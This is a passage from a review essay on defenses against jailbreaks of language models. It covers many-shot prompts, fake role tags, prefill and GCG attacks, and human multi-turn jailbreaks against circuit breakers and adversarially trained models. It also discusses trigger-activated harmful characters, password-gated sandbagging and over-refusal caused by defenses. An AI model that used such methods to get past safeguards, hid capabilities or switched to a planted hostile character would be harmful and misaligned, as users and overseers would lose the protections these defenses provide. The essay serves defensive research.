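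They also tried two defenses that change the prompt, not the weights. Putting 20 examples of refusals before the user's text hardly helped, lowering the attack success rate with 205 harmful examples from 61 to 54 percent. Putting a short warning both before and after the user's text lowered it to 2 percent. However, they did not measure how often the warning made the model refuse harmless requests, and they did not test it against attackers who knew about it.

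### A flatter slope in a small model

A year later, Nina Panickssery, who had worked on that paper, and Christopher Ackerman combined fine-tuning with a second defense, input sanitization. Special tokens mark the roles in a conversation. If a user's message can contain those tokens, the model can't reliably distinguish invented turns from real ones. A company that hosts the model can strip the tokens from users' messages, so that an attacker has to mark the invented turns with made-up tags.

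This had looked unpromising because Anil and colleagues had earlier found that changing the format of the examples moved the intercept without changing the slope much, and if anything made the attack more effective.

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 texts. The attack prompts among them contained 8 to 65 examples of insults, or 8 to 49 examples of answers to harmful questions. Half of these prompts used the real role tags and half used made-up ones. Every prompt ended with a proper reply, which was the only part the model learned from. The rest of the texts were ordinary conversations, plus a few number puzzles that the model had to solve from examples, to preserve its ability to learn in context.

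They tested the result on prompts with up to 48 examples, using insults and three sets of harmful questions. Each slope in the table is the change in the logarithm of the loss when the number of examples doubles. A negative slope means that more examples make the harmful reply more likely.

| Test set | Untuned, made-up tags | Fine-tuned, real tags | Fine-tuned, made-up tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
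| Harmful questions, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

In three of the four sets, the slope disappeared or turned slightly positive, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker. The exception was set 1, which is odd because it supplied some of the training data, while sets 2 and 3 were new to the model.

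Fine-tuning greatly improved the replies themselves. Ackerman and Panickssery had two other language models judge whether each reply was appropriate. After 48 insulting examples with real tags, the untuned model replied appropriately 3 to 4 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model 97 to 100 percent. The share of appropriate replies rose from about 55 to 98 percent on set 1, and from 71–79 percent to 96–99 percent on the other two sets.

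For this model, sanitization (stripping the tags) without fine-tuning did just as well on harmful questions, with 99 to 100 percent appropriate replies in all three sets. On insults, only 27 to 46 percent of its replies were appropriate, depending on the judge. Testing only harmful questions could therefore have suggested that fine-tuning added nothing to sanitization.

The fine-tuning did little damage elsewhere. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before on a test of borderline cases, and it scored 7.73 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.85 for the untuned model, a difference well within the noise. It was also as good as before at learning a new task from examples, which was to label the digits in strings of ones and zeros as odd or even. This is some evidence that a defense need not damage in-context learning in general, though it comes from only one simple task. But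 in long friendly conversations, judges who saw both models' replies preferred the untuned model's more than twice as often, apparently because the fine-tuned model explained less.

Another version of the training also taught the model to predict some of the fake assistant's replies, not just the proper reply at the end. Under the mixture model, this should help because it weakens the evidence that each example carries. It did flatten the slopes remarkably well, but Ackerman and Panickssery dropped it as too dangerous because the language model might have been learning to misbehave.

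### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference in slopes to the made-up tags in their training data. They say that the model fine-tuned without those tags did not generalize beyond its training set. This is plausible, because a model that has only seen attacks in one format may learn to recognize the format. They suspect that sanitization worked partly because Llama 3.1 8B is too weak to recognize unfamiliar tags as marking turns in a conversation. If so, sanitization would protect a more capable model less.

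The difference in prompt lengths may matter at least as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so they were testing whether the effect of training extended to longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 examples and tested on 48, so their slope could be flat within the training range and become steep again beyond it.

They acknowledge this possibility but point out that Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope on larger models with hundreds of examples. Those models, however, had not had this kind of training. They also suggest that fine-tuning on longer attacks might solve the problem if it arose. It might, but developers would have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever they lengthened the context window.

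The studies also used different models. The flat slopes come from a single model with 8 billion parameters, and no one appears to have published a replication on a larger one. This gap is serious because larger models learned misbehavior faster in the earlier study.

### Where the fine-tuned model should break

The projection that about 256 examples would overcome the fine-tuned model applies to set 1, where the loss still fell as examples were added. Ackerman and Panickssery judged that jailbreaks on this set begin when the loss falls to about 1 (a log loss of zero).

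The paper's own numbers allow a check of the projection of 256 examples. The fitted line for the fine-tuned model starts at 0.10. With real tags it falls by 0.011 per doubling, so it reaches zero after about 9.1 doublings, or roughly 550 examples. With made-up tags it falls by 0.013 per doubling and reaches zero at roughly 210 examples. The projection lies between the two, but the lines are so shallow that small errors greatly change where they reach zero. The margin of error on the real-tag slope alone allows anything from about 210 to 2,200 examples.

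The threshold is even less certain. With made-up tags, the untuned model's line had already fallen below zero, to −0.06, by 48 examples, yet 99 percent of its replies were appropriate. If the fine-tuned model's line could also fall that low without harm, the model would withstand at least 5,000 examples, or more than 600,000 tokens.

The projected attack seemed out of reach only because Ackerman and Panickssery took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. That figure is wrong. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) gives the 8B version a context length of 128,000 tokens, and the model card reproduced in *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the same number. The smaller figure may come from software settings, since a packaged version of the model on Hugging Face uses 8,192 tokens unless the user asks for more.

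The model's actual context window has room for about 1,000 examples of the same length. The projected attack would fill about a quarter of it, and even 550 examples would fit. Only the most optimistic estimates put the number of examples needed above what the window can hold. The limit that seemed to protect the model applied only to the experiment, and the same researchers could have tested 256 examples directly.

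For insults the line doesn't fall at all, but 48 examples are too few to conclude that no many-shot prompt, however long, could bring out a hostile character.

The attackers in these tests did not adapt either. Ackerman and Panickssery drew the examples at random and made up the tags in the same way for training and testing. They did not combine the examples with another jailbreak, although the earlier study had shown that this helps, or search for examples that the fine-tuned model handled badly. Their results show that a small model can learn to resist a known attack at familiar lengths. This is useful, but it does not show that fine-tuning makes attacks harder in general.

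### One refusal at the end of the prompt

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEnd, a newer defense that needs no training. It adds one fixed example between the user's question and the model's reply, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines.

The idea came from watching a model's activations while the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16. The activations for a fixed harmful question drifted steadily away from the region where the model represents harmful requests and toward the region for harmless ones. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. Under certain approximations, reading harmful examples shifts the activations in the same direction as training on them would. A safe example should then push the other way:

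*total shift ≈ shift from the harmful examples + shift from the safe example*

They argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has taught the model to treat all kinds of harmful requests alike, so the push toward refusal is concentrated and strong.

This explanation has problems. Models such as Llama process text from left to right, so an example placed after the question cannot change the activations for the question, only those for later text. The position of the safe example also matters a great deal, which it shouldn't if the shifts simply added up. On Llama 3.1 8B, many-shot prompts succeeded 63.5 percent of the time with no defense, 58 percent with the safe example at the start, 42.5 percent with it in the middle, and 4.2 percent with it at the end. It seems more likely that the model gives special weight to whatever it read last. The results of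 Anil and colleagues fit this too, since refusals at the start of the prompt did little and a warning repeated at the end did a lot.

The defense may work well even if the theory is wrong. Chen and colleagues report these success rates for many-shot prompts on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests:

| Model | No defense | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
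| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper describes these as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere it reports that Llama reached 63.5 percent at 64 examples and that Qwen rose from 22 percent at 32 examples to 39.5 percent at 256. The undefended figures may therefore be each model's worst case, which would exaggerate the improvement at 32 examples.

Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 32 to 256 helped the attacker very little against SafeEnd. On Llama and Qwen, the success rate stayed at about 4 percent or less throughout that range. The same was true of two larger models. Without the defense, 256 examples succeeded 10.7 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 percent on DeepSeek-V3, and with it the rate never exceeded 2.5 percent on either. The 256-example prompts also confirm that Llama 3.1 8B can take in as many examples as Ackerman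 and Panickssery thought would break their fine-tuned version.

SafeEnd also has little effect on normal use. It added about a twentieth of a second to each reply on Llama. Refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests rose only from 9.0 to 9.2 percent, and scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. Chen and colleagues did not compare SafeEnd with the method of Ackerman and Panickssery, but they did compare it with two fine-tuning methods designed for attacks spread over several turns. With these methods, many-shot prompts still succeeded on Llama 25 and 28 percent of the time. The more effective one also raised refusals of harmless requests from 9 to 28 percent.

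The main omission is again attackers who adapt to the defense. SafeEnd reduced the success rate of two kinds of multi-turn attack to zero on all four models, and one of those attacks had succeeded on every request in a test of GPT-4o. But Chen and colleagues do not report any attacks redesigned with SafeEnd in mind, and they leave "more adaptive adversaries" to future work. The safe example is fixed and the paper prints it in full, so an attacker can write a prompt that takes into account the exact text that will follow the question. No one knows how much that would help. Anyone running a downloaded model can also leave the example out.

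Chen and colleagues also did not test for harmful characters. All their attacks asked for harmful content, and the safe example shows an assistant refusing such a request. A prompt full of insults that ends with a harmless question about guitars contains no harmful request to refuse. Sanitization stopped harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B but left most of the insults in place, and SafeEnd could have the same weakness.

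## Adversarial training and representation rerouting

Ackerman and Panickssery trained their model on randomly chosen attacks, so its training included few of the ones that worked best against it. Adversarial training searches for those attacks and repeats the search as the model changes. Other methods train the model's activations directly rather than working on prompts. The best of these defenses made automated single-message attacks fail almost every time. But skilled people who could hold a conversation with the defended models succeeded more than half the time, usually in about 15 minutes.

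### Training against the worst input

Researchers first developed adversarial training for image recognition, where a change to a picture that people can't see may cause a network to misclassify it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states the problem in a form that later work still uses:

*min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]*

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for the right output, and L for the loss, which is large when the network gets the output wrong. E is the average over the training data, and S is the set of changes an attacker may make. The inner maximization finds the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change. Training alternates between the two because each update can create a new weakness.

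Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99 percent of the time under each of nine disguises, but only half the time under a tenth. If training used random examples, nine-tenths of them would use disguises that hardly work, whereas the inner search would select the tenth disguise.

Adversarial training protects only against the changes in S. For images, S can be every change below a certain size, but nobody can list every way of wording a request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) compare the result to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against the attacks they know and attackers find new ones.

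The inner search is also slow for language models, because a prompt consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) used GCG, an automated search that needs access to the model's weights and looks for a string of tokens that makes a chosen harmful reply likely. GCG took 20 minutes on a high-end processor to produce one prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's defense, R2D2, saves time by keeping a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and improving them during training. At each of 500 steps, it takes eight prompts from the pool, runs five rounds of search on them against the current model, then updates the weights. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

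Each update reduces the sum

*−log(1 − p(harmful reply)) − log p(refusal) + ordinary training loss*

The first term grows without limit as the harmful reply becomes certain and falls to zero as it becomes impossible. The second rewards a fixed refusal. The third is computed on normal conversations and keeps the model useful. Training took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Searching from scratch for all 4,000 prompts would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours.

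GCG succeeded 5.9 percent of the time against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8 and 30.2 percent against the next most resistant models, two Llama 2 chat models. R2D2 helped against every attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model rewrote the request in ordinary English.

The loss of usefulness is harder to estimate. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, the R2D2 model got 6.0. Mazeika and colleagues compared this with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, a model with the same origin. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, report 7.6 for the same model, which would make the loss about three times as large.

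### Perturbing activations instead of text

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack from the prompt to the activations. Call the model's early layers f and its later layers g, so that its output for a prompt x is g(f(x)). Latent adversarial training adds a perturbation δ between them:

*attacker: choose δ, no larger than ε, to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful reply)*

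*model: choose θ to minimize L(g(f(x) + δ), safe reply)*

The attacker makes the harmful reply as likely as possible, and the model learns to give the safe reply anyway. Because activations are continuous, a few gradient steps can find a damaging perturbation δ without trying tokens one by one. The researchers perturbed four layers at once, only at the prompt's token positions.

Users of a hosted model cannot change its activations directly, but measurements by Lu and colleagues suggest that prompts bring out another character by shifting them. A model that withstands every shift up to size ε should therefore withstand many prompts nobody has thought of. The training does not cover prompts that cause larger shifts. It also may not cover prompts that gradually change the model's own replies, because it did not shift the activations at those positions.

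Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B in its original form, after plain refusal training, and after refusal training with perturbations to the activations and the input token embeddings. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefill | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
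| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompt with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement in three of the four rows, including the one for many-shot prompts. The many-shot result is encouraging, but a single success rate can't show whether a longer prompt would have worked. The researchers also say they could still jailbreak the model by hand.

The method took little compute. It needed nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training, while R2D2 needed more than 6,500 times as many. The gap in processor time was smaller, but R2D2 still used about 36 times as much as the new method. The trained Llama 3 still complied with 99.8 percent of harmless requests, though its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent.

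Another of their experiments comes closer to a harmful character. It used five models with a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes a model switch from harmless to harmful behavior. Ordinary preference training usually left the backdoor working, because the training data didn't contain the phrase. Adding perturbations that pushed the models toward harmful replies largely disabled it, still without using the phrase in training. For one model, a separate scoring model rated replies to prompts with the phrase at −7.0 before training, −1.3 after preference training and 2.8 after training with perturbations, compared with 3.9 when the phrase was absent. So developers can use the method to suppress a bad mode of behavior without knowing what triggers it, at least when they have examples of the behavior.

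Adversarially trained models still fail in simple ways. A model may resist an elaborate machine-made prompt but answer the same request once it is translated. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain this by distinguishing two errors. Most research has tried to reduce the first, which comes from failing to find the worst perturbation near a training prompt. The second comes from having too few training prompts to represent the ways people write, and more searching near those prompts does not correct it.

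Their method generates more varied prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They fix a harmful reply and have this model write prompts that would plausibly lead to it. They keep the 16 most effective of 1,000 candidates for each kind of harm, which gives 1,600 prompts, and then train against perturbations of those. They prove that the average worst-case loss on real text differs from the loss on generated text by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε now measures how far the generated prompts depart from real ones. The bound helps only if ε is small, which is hard to check because human language is so varied.

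Hu and colleagues report that models trained this way were considerably more robust than models trained on a fixed set of prompts. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, but they list only single-message attacks.

### How circuit breakers work

Zou and colleagues argue that refusal training and adversarial training both teach a model to refuse when it recognizes a bad request, but leave in place the internal states that produce harmful text. An attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach those states. Zou and colleagues instead propose representation rerouting, which targets the harmful states themselves. They call the result a circuit breaker because it interrupts the model while it is producing harmful text.

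The method uses two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text. The researchers often delete the harmful requests from this set and keep only the answers, because a model with safety training would represent the requests as things to refuse. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals.

They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy by means of an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the existing ones. Both copies read the same text. Let a be the activations of the frozen copy at a chosen layer and b those of the copy in training. For harmful text, the loss is

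*rerouting loss = max(0, cos(a, b))*

The cosine is 1 when a and b point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction until the two have nothing in common. The maximum stops the process there, since pushing b to point the opposite way would serve no purpose. For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two:

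*retain loss = ‖a − b‖*

This keeps everything else where it was. The weights on the two losses change during training. At step t of T, the total is

*α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss*

where α is a constant. At the start all the weight is on rerouting, at the halfway point three-quarters of it is, and by the end the two count equally. Training thus disrupts the harmful states first and then repairs whatever else it has disturbed.

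These losses do not specify what the model should say when rerouting takes effect. The later layers receive activations unlike any they have learned to use, so the model usually produces gibberish. When Zou and colleagues prefilled a reply with the opening of some drug instructions, the activations departed from their original direction before the model generated any text.

The table gives success rates from their tests, in percent. The average covers ten tests, one of them with no attack at all.

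| Attack | Mistral 7B | with R2D2 | with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewriting by another model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefill | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

(Sheshadri and colleagues used a different grader, so their figures for Llama 3 aren't comparable with these.)

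R2D2 worked best against GCG, the attack used in its training, and left the model open to others. Circuit breakers were trained without any attack, and their protection was much more even across attacks. The prefill result matters most for in-context elicitation, because even when a reply began by agreeing to a harmful request, rerouting mostly stopped the model from going on to comply. Rerouting also cut harmful actions by a Llama 3 agent by 83 percent when the attacker could force the agent to start by calling a particular tool.

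Scores on tests of ability fell by less than 1 percent, but Llama 3's refusal rate on a sample of real users' requests rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent. Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on its activations. The only attack that worked against it needed direct access to the model's input embeddings and succeeded 7.9 percent of the time.

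The protection depended on what the circuit breaker set contained. When the researchers trained the model on one category of harm and tested it on that category and the others, it resisted best in the category it had trained on. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime protected less well against other harms than training on a broad one. They suggest that adding suitable examples might also reduce dishonesty or power-seeking, but they didn't test this.

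### What human testers found

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) attacked both circuit-breaker models with a 100 percent success rate. Their attacks used access to the models' internals, which users of a hosted model don't have.

The evidence from human testers is more worrying for hosted models. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, recruited experienced testers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. They had only a chat window, so they could not use prefill, edit the model's earlier replies or see its internals. Up to three testers could try each of the 240 harmful requests, and each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. Other people and a language model checked the answers. All the defended models were versions of Llama 3 8B.

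| Defense | Automated attacks | Human testers | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The first two figures for automated attacks count a request as answered if any of six attacks worked. The figure for Cygnet comes from Zou and colleagues, who may have used different settings. Even so, resistance to automated attacks did not predict resistance to people. Cygnet looked the strongest under automated attack, but human testers beat it more often than they beat the simpler circuit breakers.

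The average times leave out failed attempts. If each failure took the full half-hour, a success took 27 to 42 minutes of skilled work on average, including failures, and somewhat more where several people tried. That is much more work than typing a request and getting an answer, but an ordinary person could spare the time. Li and colleagues add that their testers had to cover 240 requests, while a criminal who wanted one answer could spend much longer on it.

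The results also don't show how much harder the defenses made attacks, because the comparison includes no undefended model. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) partly fills this gap by testing Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers. An automated multi-turn attack succeeded 54.2 percent of the time against the model with circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the model without them. The study covered only ten harmful goals, but if the result holds more widely, circuit breakers made single-message attacks about ten times less successful and hardly affected multi-turn attacks like this one.

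Li and colleagues warn against attributing the gap between human and automated attackers to conversation alone, because the human attackers could also vary the randomness of the model's replies, learn from its mistakes and make many attempts in half an hour. But about 92 percent of the human attackers' successes took more than one turn.

The testers' comments also suggest that the defenses reduced usefulness more than the benchmarks indicated. One tester reported that a reply to a general question about what doctors do could turn into gibberish once it mentioned disease. After one such reply, the circuit-breaker model often produced only gibberish, so the tester had to start again. Another thought all the defended models were so cautious that users would look for an alternative. These comments come from a few people who were deliberately provoking the models, and ordinary users would presumably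 see fewer failures.

Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, so none of this refutes their paper, but it leaves open why the protection did not extend to longer conversations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) reports that the 2025 study found that the model's activations for its own reply drifted toward the region for harmless text as turns accumulated. A circuit breaker trained to react to harmful-looking activations would then not be triggered.

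Husieva and Alvarez looked at the user's messages instead, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters under three kinds of multi-turn attack. The activations on those messages made harmful and harmless conversations easier to distinguish as the attack went on. But the direction that marked harm was only weakly related to the direction that separated failed attacks from successful ones. The two findings are compatible, because the model may represent the user's side of the conversation as harmful while representing its own next sentence as harmless. If so, a defense that monitors only the reply misses the better signal. Husieva and Alvarez did not test a defense or establish causation.

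Later variants have added conversations to the training data. *X-Boundary* (2025) reports that this lowers the success rate of multi-turn attacks but makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Adding more borderline harmless examples reversed the increase in refusals but sharply raised the attacks' success rate again. An extra loss term reduced refusals further without the same rise in attack success. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) instead adjusts a model while it is running. Against attacks that adapted from turn to turn, one version raised the share of failed attacks by about 15 percentage points and a stronger one by about 30. Neither result suggests that an attack would take more effort than a determined attacker could manage.

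### Whether the harmful behavior is gone

A defense could fail against one kind of attack because it didn't cover that attack, or because it only blocked the known ways of prompting the harmful behavior and left the behavior itself intact. The difference affects how much effort an attack takes, because if training had removed the behavior, a prompt could bring it back only by teaching it to the model from scratch.

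Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, offer the most direct evidence on circuit breakers. They studied models trained to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. Without circuit breakers, setting a few activations to the values they have when the password is present recovered 99 percent of the lost accuracy. After they added circuit breakers, the same change recovered none of it, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent. Rerouting happens each time the model processes text, so it undoes a fixed change made earlier in the network.

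Yet with the password, the model with circuit breakers still scored within four percentage points of the original ceiling. Le and colleagues conclude that rerouting leaves an ability "gated, not destroyed". They add that removing the adapter restores the earlier model, but removing an adapter always does that, so it proves little. The password result is better evidence because the adapter was still in place. However, the password was meant to keep working, so the experiment shows that rerouting can leave an ability intact behind a strong barrier, not that it always does. The experiment also tested the ability to answer school science questions, which is very different from playing a harmful character.

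For latent adversarial training, the best evidence comes from attempts to make a model forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. Sheshadri and colleagues took models that had apparently forgotten it and retrained them up to 20 times on the same two examples. This closed 75 percent of the gap with the original model on average, or 60 percent if the training to forget had included perturbed activations. Two examples can't contain that much knowledge, so most of it must have survived, though the perturbations made it harder to recover. The researchers had hoped their method would remove the parts of the network responsible for bad behavior, and they say the results support this idea but don't confirm it.

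Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on R2D2, but its uneven record suggests that it mainly blocks particular attacks rather than removing the model's ability to give harmful answers. The model still gives them in 47 percent of cases after a prefill.

Harmful characters add a difficulty because developers may not want to remove them from the model. A novelist needs convincing threats from a fictional kidnapper, but the same sentences would be abuse if addressed to a real user. Rerouting that text wherever it appears would leave the novelist with gibberish, while putting it in the retain set would preserve what an attacker wants. The defense would have to reroute the activations only when the model itself had taken on the hostile role, and none of these experiments was designed to separate the two cases. One finding hints that such behavior resists training less than the overall figures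 suggest: Li and colleagues found that requests for harassment and bullying were harder for automated attacks than for people.

### Reasoning about the rules

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment, which trains these models to use those steps to check a request against written rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the method. Developers collect harmful and harmless prompts, label each with a category such as self-harm or harassment, and write a policy for every category. A strong reasoning model receives each prompt with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and a reply. A scoring model discards poor responses. The developers then remove the policy from the remaining examples and fine-tune the target model on them, so that it learns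 to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. They often follow this with reinforcement learning.

Training a model to reason about safety might generalize better than training it on refusals, because the model learns why a request is unacceptable and could apply that reason to disguised requests unlike those in its training. Pathmanathan and Huang transferred reasoning from seven reasoning models to six models without such training, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. The six models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers, though inconsistently. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try got a safe one more than half the time.

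Inconsistency helps an attacker who can try again. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in four, eight attempts have a 90 percent chance of producing at least one.

The model's activations at the end of the unsafe replies were also closer to those of the same model before the training. Pathmanathan and Huang take this as a sign that unsafe behavior survives from the original model and sometimes reappears. The mixture account would predict roughly this, although a similarity in activations doesn't establish the cause. They used the pattern as a defense by generating eight replies and keeping the one whose activations were least like the original model's. That cut attack success rates by 28 to 35 percent across three sets of tests, but it also reduced scores in mathematics and general knowledge by about 8 and 11 percent and required generating eight times as much text.

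Developers can also let a model reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much this helps against attacks, using the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models without training them against the attacks. They varied both the attacker's resources, such as the length of a many-shot prompt, and how much computation the model spent on reasoning. In one group of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker had filled with text meant to make the model answer 42 or give the correct answer plus one.

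In many of these tests, the attack's success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. This is striking for many-shot prompts because the number of examples the attacker could use was not capped and the model was not trained on them. There were exceptions, including a few settings where a little more reasoning at first made the attack more likely to work. The arithmetic tasks are also easy to judge, since the model is told plainly what to ignore and every problem has one right answer.

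When another language model searched for new wordings of harmful requests, however, the success rate did not always fall as the target model reasoned more. The attacker often found a version that the target could answer without clearly breaking a rule. Zaremba and colleagues compare the target to a judge, whom more time can help to apply the law but not to fix its loopholes.

The rules about characters have many loopholes of this kind. An assistant may play a murderer in a thriller, imitate a scammer to train bank staff, or argue for a view it rejects. Longer reasoning could help it notice that a story has turned into real advice on cheating a relative, but it will help less if the rules don't define where acting ends. Reasoning adds a check on whether to let the harmful character speak but doesn't remove that character, and an attacker can try to satisfy the check or get around it.

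Extra reasoning seems to work best on top of other defenses. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that it adds more robustness to models that are already robust. The proposed explanation is that reasoning can help a model follow its safety rules only if an attack resembles something in its training, and adversarial training increases the range of attacks that do. But the provider has to pay for the extra computation on every request, even though the great majority come from people with no bad intentions.

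The benefit also depends on hiding the reasoning from attackers. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But when attackers could access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the steps does not fully solve the problem, because attackers can sometimes extract them, and a model that uses software tools while it reasons can be open to attack before it reaches an answer.

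## Holding the model in its assistant character

Refusal training and reasoning leave the harmful characters in the model and are meant to stop it from acting on them. Other defenses work on the character directly. Researchers look for a pattern in the activations that shows which character the model has taken on, then keep the activations close to those of the Assistant. In the main test so far, this removed nearly 60 percent of the harmful replies that role-play jailbreaks produced, without lowering the model's scores on ability tests. That is a useful improvement, but an attacker can offset it by making about two and a half times as many attempts.

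### The trace a harmful character leaves

A defense of this kind works only if the harmful character can be detected in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues found evidence that it can while investigating why training on wrong advice had made GPT-4o malicious. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrote the model's activations on each token as a sum of up to 64 "features" from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They measured every feature's activity before and after this training and examined the features whose activity had risen most.

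In ordinary text, one feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they added it to the normal GPT-4o's activations, the model answered like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the badly trained models made them behave better.

The feature also responds to prompts. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 jailbreak prompts from a public collection, used another model to pick out those that describe a lawless persona for the model to adopt, and scored each prompt by the feature's peak activity. The scores separated persona jailbreaks from 15,000 ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, meaning a random persona jailbreak scored higher than a random ordinary instruction 96 percent of the time. The AUROC for separating persona jailbreaks from other kinds of jailbreak was 0.93, so the feature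 seems to track the character and not just the jailbreak attempt.

With an AUROC of 0.96, a filter that flagged 1 percent of the ordinary instructions would catch only about 56 percent of the persona jailbreaks, if both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width. The ordinary instructions were also an easy comparison, because few of them would involve villains. A novelist's request for a kidnapper's monologue would be harder to tell from a jailbreak. The toxic persona feature also covers only one sort of bad character. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not state more falsehoods, whereas a feature linked to sarcasm did lead to falsehoods, so a smooth liar might not trigger the toxic persona feature at all.

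Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested how much easier an attack becomes once a model has learned a harmful character. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers from an evil, a sycophantic or a fabricating assistant, then sent 100 malicious requests in prompts framed to suit that character. The original models gave usable harmful answers 0 to 1 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned models did so 45 to 81 percent of the time. Learning the evil character hardly changed the models' general knowledge scores, so an attacker would lose little capability by using it.

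In the mixture model's terms, the fine-tuning had raised the prior on a harmful character, so a prompt that had been nearly useless now worked reliably. The evil model's activations moved along a direction associated with evil when the attacks succeeded, but hardly moved when plain malicious requests failed. Su and colleagues note that this evidence is only correlational.

They also built models that took on the character only after a trigger, such as a rare word. Without the trigger, the models refused 92 to 97 percent of malicious requests, about as often as a safe model. With it, they gave usable harmful answers 44 to 95 percent of the time. Ordinary safety tests could therefore miss such a character. An attacker who can only write prompts could not plant the character, but could exploit one that somebody else had planted.

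### Measuring distance from the Assistant

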